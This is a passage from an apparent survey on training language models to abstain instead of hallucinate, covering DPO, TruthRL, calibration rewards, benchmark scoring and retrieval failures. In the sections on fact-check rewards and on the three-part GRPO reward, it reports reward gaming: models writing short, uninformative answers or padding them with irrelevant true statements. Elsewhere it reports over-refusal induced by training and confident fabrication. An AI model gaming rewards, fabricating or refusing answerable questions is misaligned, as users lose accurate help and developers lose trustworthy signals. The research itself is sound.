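Preference training and reinforcement learning score answers that the model itself has written, so a developer can penalize a false answer more than an abstention. Supervised fine-tuning on a correct answer can't do this, because it lowers the probability of both wrong answers and "I don't know".

### When an answer is worth the risk

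Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-L$. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)L$$

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays only when this expression is positive, which means

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L=0$ the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With $L=1$ the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $L=3$ only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 at $L=0$, 0.2 at $L=1$ and −0.6 at $L=3$, so the model should give it in the first two cases and abstain in the third.

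Kalai and colleagues also write the rule with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t=L/(1+L)$ for an abstention, where $L$ is the penalty for an error in the original version. An error penalty of 3 therefore creates the same incentive as 75% credit for abstaining.

A model can raise its score under such a rule by getting more questions right or by abstaining on questions it used to get wrong. The penalty does not by itself raise $p$, and it helps only if the model can estimate $p$ at least roughly.

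### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\hat p(y_c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\hat p(y_r\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then with $\beta=1$ the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss depends only on how the two fractions compare, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less probable, as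 long as the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor. The pairs also don't record how much better one answer was than the other.

Preference training usually uses pairs of answers ranked by people. In 2023 Tian and colleagues instead ranked the answers with automatic fact checks, using tools such as FActScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against reference text. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. FLAME's second stage took the same approach.

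Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, repeated this kind of training as a baseline for their own method. They had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each prompt and scored them with VeriScore, a checker that looks up each claim with Google Search. From each set, they took the pair with the largest gap in accuracy among those whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Without this restriction, the more factual answer tends to be shorter, so the model learns from DPO to write shorter answers.

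Across six tests of long answers, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9% after an initial round of SFT and to 67.8% after DPO. The number of supported claims per answer also rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. But a judge model rated the new answers above the original model's only 37.8% of the time, so the answers became more accurate but worse in other ways.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022, has a mixed record on facts. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a baseline on Llama 3.1 8B, using four sets of factual questions. When the model had no documents to consult, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG, the set used for training. Averaged over all four sets, however, wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8% and right answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. When the model had documents, wrong answers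 fell slightly and right answers rose slightly.

One likely reason for such results is that raters can quickly see whether an answer is fluent, detailed and confident, but checking whether it is true takes work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to check one long response by hand. If raters often skip the checking, they will rate a confident fabrication above an honest admission of doubt, and the reward model will learn to give the fabrication a higher score.

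Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence about model judges in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. When they used a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward in reinforcement learning, the share of false claims in long answers rose in both models they trained. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. How fully the answer covered the subject affected the score much more.

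### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to refusals

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the case $L=0$, so the model has nothing to gain by abstaining.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train each of four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They tested the models on questions that have no answer. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less on the same set. Shi and colleagues call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

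In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem said that the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that detail, the problem has other solutions, such as the numbers 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

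To remedy this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a condition or making it vague. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and Llama 3.1 8B refused 79%. The smallest model's refusal rate hardly changed, at 4%. The improvement was only in refusals, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems.

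The refusals carried over from maths to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these. But Shi and colleagues didn't test answerable factual questions, and a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how well the model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't.

The reward should also encourage some over-refusal. Suppose 10% of problems are unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and it solves an answerable problem with probability $p$. Refusing earns an average of 0.1 points and answering earns $0.9p$, so the model does better to refuse whenever $p$ is below about 11%. If half the problems are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.5 and answering earns $0.5p$, so the model never does better by answering. In the experiments, raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50%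 cut Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 36% to 25%.

### Separate scores for errors and abstentions

TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is the rule above with $L=1$. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

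Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, both responses get −1, which is also the group average, so the model learns nothing from the question. If abstentions get 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and the abstention scores above it, so training makes abstaining more likely.

In a group of eight with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.375. The abstention scores above that average, so training encourages it. With five right and two wrong, the average is 0.375 and training discourages the abstention. GRPO therefore pushes the model to abstain when its attempts are wrong more often than right, which matches the 50% threshold.

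Wei, Yang and colleagues trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's averages across all four. "No answer" is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | No answer, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | No answer, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
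| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| RL with two scores | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL, three scores | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model had to rely on memory, SFT on correct answers eliminated abstention, and three-quarters of the answers were wrong. In the same setting, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 33 points, but right answers also fell by one point, so the improvement came entirely from abstentions. With documents, TruthRL raised right answers by almost 7 points, while RL with two scores raised them by more than 14. TruthRL gave about 8 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the model trained with two scores, but also 29 fewer wrong ones.

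The most useful comparison for TruthRL is R-Tuning, the supervised method that replaces answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know". The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label if none was right. When given no documents, R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained about equally often. But R-Tuning got 37% of the questions it attempted right, about the same as the untrained model's 38%, while TruthRL got 60%.

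On this evidence, R-Tuning trained Llama to abstain often but not on the right questions. Part of the shortfall may have another cause, since plain SFT also lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B abstained more selectively than Llama after R-Tuning and got 46% of its attempts right, up from 27% before training. With TruthRL, it got 59% of its attempts right.

The supervised models did even worse on school maths, which none of the training covered. Llama solved 83.0% of the problems before training and 84.6% after TruthRL. After R-Tuning, it refused 91.3% and solved 2.4%. After SFT on correct answers, it solved 16.3%. The answers used for SFT probably taught it to reply without working through the problem, since a supervised model trained on its own reasoning still solved 79.5%.

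Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, $r$, while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $2p-1>r$, or $p>(1+r)/2$. Their results are for Llama on CRAG, with documents provided.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance exceeds | Right | Wrong | No answer |
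|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behavior changed in the direction the rule predicts. The paper concludes that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but it scores the three models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions zero. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 leads by 51.6 to 49.2.

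### Fact checks as a reward

TruthRL needs questions with known answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues worked with open-ended prompts instead. They took the prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected up to ten web pages for each in advance. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, served as the checker and compared each response with those pages. A response got 1 point if the checker found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

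The model earns the same point for "I don't know" as for a correct answer. In the second form of the threshold rule, this means $t=1$, so if only the reward mattered, the model should answer only when it is certain. A penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it answering. This penalty is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Kaplan and colleagues used in self-distillation. In one test with a weaker penalty, the model learned to earn the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

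The table compares ways of training Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short ones are responses to PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. AlpacaEval again measures instruction-following.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
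| SFT on the most factual of eight own answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on pairs of own answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, share of claims with support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, no contradictions found | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

SFT achieved almost nothing here, even though the researchers chose its training answers for accuracy. As in FLAME's first stage, those answers came from the model itself and still contained false claims. The better answers used for DPO also contained false claims.

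Training on the all-or-nothing reward cut the model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false.

On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% after training, and the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Right answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. This shows that the method taught the model when to abstain and left its ability to answer about the same.

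The steady AlpacaEval score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers partly selected for it. They stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general tests, including AlpacaEval.

### More facts, or safer ones

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues wanted answers that were more accurate without being shorter. They used GRPO with a reward made of three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf 1[\text{preferred}]$$

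$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those that are supported. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the original model.

They added the last term because the model learned to score well on the others without being useful. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

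Trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave the following averages on the six tests.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
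| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version that rewarded accuracy and detail scored best on the factual measures and worst on preference. It had learned to fill its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the version that rewarded accuracy and preference as their main model. It halved the unsupported claims and added 5.5 supported ones per answer, so it didn't improve just by saying less.

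That doesn't show that the model recalls more. A model can raise its count of true claims by sticking to safe ones, and the accuracy-and-detail version did this on a large scale. The preference term limits this but can't rule it out. Automatic checkers and judges also produced every figure in the table, and the researchers acknowledge that no people checked the answers.

### Rewarding honest confidence

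A model can also always answer and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide what to do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write a confidence $q$ after each answer. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores −0.01.

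It might seem that the model could do well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and rating them at 0%. To see why this doesn't pay, let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$p-\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its honest confidence in any answer, and among honestly rated answers the one most likely to be right scores highest. Not every measure of forecasts has this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer rated at 0% scores 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

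Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to vary the degree of uncertainty. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and 0 is ideal.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
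|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the second reward barely changed accuracy but made the model's confidence almost perfectly calibrated. The model still gave about as many wrong answers, but its confidence now helped identify them. A developer could make the system abstain by hiding every answer with confidence below $L/(1+L)$, and could change $L$ without retraining.

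On the six other tests, including SimpleQA, the calibration error was about half that of ordinary RL. A gap of 21 points is still large, and a threshold of 75% might let through many answers that are right only about half the time.

In a separate experiment on maths, Damani and colleagues added a short round of SFT before RL, using 500 examples of a stronger model's reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the SFT made the model forget some of what it knew.

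### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Even if methods like these work, developers have to choose to use them, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give them a reason not to. Most tests count correct answers and score an abstention as zero, the same as an error, so they too set $L=0$. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one is above zero, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 3,650 people's birthdays at random will get about ten right and about 3,640 wrong, but it will rank above a model that abstains on an accuracy leaderboard.

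"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests with no such option, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions.

The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade responses to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

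Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

The mathematical point is simple and correct, but it is harder to show that leaderboards are a major reason why models still hallucinate. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They can only have an effect through developers who use the scores to choose models, data and training methods, and the survey provides no evidence about how closely developers follow the leaderboards. Developers don't always follow them. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

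The training experiments are better evidence that scoring matters. In TruthRL, changing the reward from two scores to three was enough to move Llama from never abstaining to abstaining on nearly half the questions.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change, because a few more hallucination tests will have little influence if hundreds of other tests reward guessing. They propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in each question. For example, if the rule in the prompt is that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. If wrong answers lose no points, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess.

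They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026, using four models then among the leading systems, to see whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a simple remedy for hallucination. In this check, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

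The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns give the average score per question when the prompt stated the penalty.

| Model | Right, no penalty stated | Wrong, no penalty stated | Score, told $L=0$ | Score, told $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
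| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With ordinary questions, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per hundred, so it would be worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. When the penalty for wrong answers was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

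The result for $L=0$ needs some care because the check was different. The prompt told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had them pick the better of their two answers. Abstaining still lowers accuracy under an open rubric. The improvement is that a system that normally abstains can guess when a test calls for guesses, so it no longer loses points for its caution.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Stating the penalty is of limited use when a model misjudges how likely it is to be right. At $L=1$, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, while the consistency check alone, with no penalty stated, raised it to 0.28.

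The most obvious objection to open rubrics, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question. Someone asking about the maximum load of a lift doesn't add that a wrong answer would be dangerous, so a good assistant has to work that out. A developer could set a default penalty, but no single value would suit both that question and a request for help with a crossword. Tests with hidden penalties that depend on the context would better measure an assistant's ability to judge risk, but their designers would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

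A second objection is that models might learn to obey the rubric without becoming more reliable elsewhere. If training data contained many prompts with a stated threshold, a model could learn to be careful only when a prompt states one and to keep guessing otherwise. The case study doesn't test this, because Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts and did not train the models.

The training experiments are somewhat reassuring, since the caution that models learned through TruthRL extended from CRAG to three other sets of questions. But those were also short factual questions with known answers, unlike much of what people ask a chatbot. A direct test would be to train a model with stated penalties, then count its errors and unnecessary refusals in ordinary conversations where nobody mentions a score.

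## Retrieval and web search

Training with a penalty for errors can teach a model to respond "I don't know", but the user still has no answer. Retrieval gives the model documents found by a search so it can answer from them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the web search in today's chatbots is one form of it.

### From recalling a fact to reporting a text

Suppose a company moved its head office from Lyon to Turin after the cutoff date of a model's training data. When a user asks where the head office is, the system turns the question into a search query. A search engine compares the query with a collection of documents, often cut into short passages, and returns the closest matches. The system adds these to the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer, citing the passage it relied on. In many current systems, the model writes the query itself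 and searches again if the results don't answer the question.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. It adds a passage $z$ to the prompt $c$, which changes the probability of a response $r$ from $\hat p(r\mid c)$ to $\hat p(r\mid c,z)$. The model still predicts the next token, but it now has to find "Turin" in the passage and report it instead of recalling it.

Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a retriever together with a text generator. The retriever gives each passage $z$ a probability for the question $x$, and the system averages over the $k$ best passages:

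$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x,z,y_1\dots y_{i-1})$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $y_i$ its tokens. The product is ordinary next-token prediction with a passage added. Suppose the retriever gives 80% of the weight to a news report of the move and 20% to an old directory. If the generator answers "Turin" 90% of the time from the report and 5% from the directory, the total is 73%. Even if it always answered "Turin" from the report, the total would rise only to 81%, because the directory would still have 20% of the weight. Today's systems usually put several passages into one prompt instead of averaging, but they depend on the search in much the same way.

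Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could change the system's answers by changing the documents it searched. They asked it about world leadership positions whose holder had changed between 2016 and 2018. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly when it searched the Wikipedia edition from the matching year, and 12% or less when it searched the other edition.

Search now works very well for short questions with well-documented answers. The full-size gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 95.1% with web search, which leaves little to gain because some of the questions are faulty. Search also improves long answers on familiar subjects. On FActScore's biographies, gpt-5-thinking's error rate falls from 3.7% without browsing to 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate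 (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

Search also makes a model's own memory matter less. Google's FACTS benchmark tests recall and search with separate sets of questions, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports the scores of three models. From memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. With search, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The gap between best and worst fell from 46 points to 11. Because the questions differ, the change in a model's score doesn't measure how much search helped it.

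### Passages that are missing or incomplete

A search can fail even when the right passage exists. Fan and colleagues found this problem in SAFE, a widely used automatic fact checker. SAFE searches Google but reads only the snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or a footnote. They built a checker that opens the pages and PDFs. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 92.5% between the two annotators. The sample had only slightly more than 120 claims, so the difference between the checkers is about seven claims. Still, a chatbot that reads only snippets would presumably miss the same evidence.

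More often, perhaps, the search returns something relevant that doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

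Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the questions and passages by this definition. In an earlier check, its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. In Musique, a test whose questions combine two to four facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

When the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer a question, the ideal model would abstain unless it could fill the gap from memory. The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested often gave a wrong answer instead. Adding passages also made the models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, GPT-4o on 34.4% and 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100% and 18.6%. Some of that fall is desirable, since the passages do answer some of the questions, and a model that abstains on everything is probably following its instructions rather than recognizing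 what it doesn't know. But wrong answers to questions with insufficient passages are still failures. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supporting text, whether or not it helps, may make a model more confident.

The models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient, so a rule to abstain in all such cases would discard many right answers. Sometimes the models guessed correctly between two options. In other cases the passage contained only part of the necessary information and the model had to recall the rest. For example, one passage listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to remember which part one of them played in a sitcom. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence, and made the system abstain when the predicted risk was too high.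 This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On Musique, where Gemma did poorly, adding the sufficiency label was no better than using confidence alone.

Supervised fine-tuning was less successful. The researchers trained models on examples in which they had replaced some of the answers with "I don't know". In one version, they did this only where the passages were insufficient. The fine-tuned models often gave more right answers than before, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral 3 could learn to abstain more, but it then gave fewer right answers.

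### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

*FineTuneBench* (2024) warns that models don't reliably follow supplied text, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. In the head office example, a model that relied on its pretraining instead would still answer "Lyon" after reading the report of the move.

Models also often make the opposite mistake, replacing a correct answer with a false one from a document. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou took over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents. The six models they tested made this mistake more than 60% of the time. They made it less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when they were less confident in their original answer.

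That is a reasonable way to weigh evidence, but it protects least against small errors. A dose that is wrong by a factor of two can be more dangerous than an absurd one. Telling the model to always trust the document would fix the mistake about Lyon but make the mistake about the dose worse. The model needs to judge, at least roughly, which source is more reliable on each point, and the passage may contain little evidence of that.

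### HalluHard and claims that their sources don't support

A model can also cite a real, relevant source for something the source doesn't contain. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the test's designers required answers that would not change over time. The paper exists and the citation is correct, so someone who checks only that the paper exists will miss the error.

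Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, published in February 2026, to catch errors like this. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. A typical medical question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer. After each answer, another language model writes a follow-up question as the user, for three turns in all. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

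The checker then takes up to five claims from each answer and searches for the cited source. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the content. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the checker instead looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole answer. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the other three subjects, which gave up to 1,500 claims per subject and model.

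The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models tested both with and without web search. These models were among the leading systems at the time.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
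| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, almost entirely because of drops in research and medicine. Its rate in programming rose slightly with search, by about 20 answers in 600, but that could easily be chance, as could GPT-5.2's small rise in law.

On research questions, the study reports that with search, wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims, and unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap because a claim with a wrong reference usually has unsupported content too. Subtracting the wrong-reference rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a source correctly but misreport it.

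| Research questions | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported content | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search corrected most of GPT-5.2's faulty references, but the model still misreported its sources in nearly half of all claims, almost the same rate as without search. Search halved Opus 4.5's misreported sources, but they still made up about three-quarters of its remaining errors.

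When the models misreported a source, often they probably hadn't read it. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, though the checker could. GPT-5.2 also tended to retrieve research papers where Claude cited encyclopedias, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract has to invent the details or recall them from training. Citing a paper for details the model hasn't seen is still a failure, but better tools could prevent some of these failures without any change to the model.

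HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so its rates don't measure how often models make false statements. Models without search have to cite from memory, which is harder than getting the claim right. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* therefore overstates the result when it says Opus 4.5 with search gave incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. The article contrasts the benchmark with a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that language models no longer hallucinate. HalluHard is good evidence against that claim, since unsupported citations are a serious fault in law or medicine even when the statement is true.

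Errors also carried over from one turn of a conversation to the next. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again. This resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found within single answers. In programming, the rates fell, probably because the follow-ups were narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

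### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions to see when models abstain. The questions asked about either things that don't exist, such as invented paintings and papers, or real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For art and research, they used the same question templates for both kinds, so only the subject's existence and fame could explain a difference.

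The models were more likely to abstain on the invented subjects than on the obscure real ones, where they guessed more often. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real title appears in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess, whereas an invented one doesn't appear at all. This fits the evidence that a familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal. Tests that use only invented subjects will therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

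The result also matters for search, because in many systems the model decides whether to search. If the model treats an obscure chemist's name as familiar, it may answer from memory when a search would help most. The test didn't measure this, but the risk is a reason to make search the default for questions about particular people, papers and places. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning, especially on obscure subjects, so reasoning may also make a model more likely to search when it needs to, though DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend in abstention.

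### Genuine sources that are wrong or out of date

About 200 of HalluHard's legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents from large legal databases. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, although some legal publishers had advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

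In one of the errors, Lexis+ AI relied on a real but outdated source. Asked about the constitutional test for abortion laws in the United States, it gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A reader who followed the citation would find that standard in the case, even though it was no longer the law.

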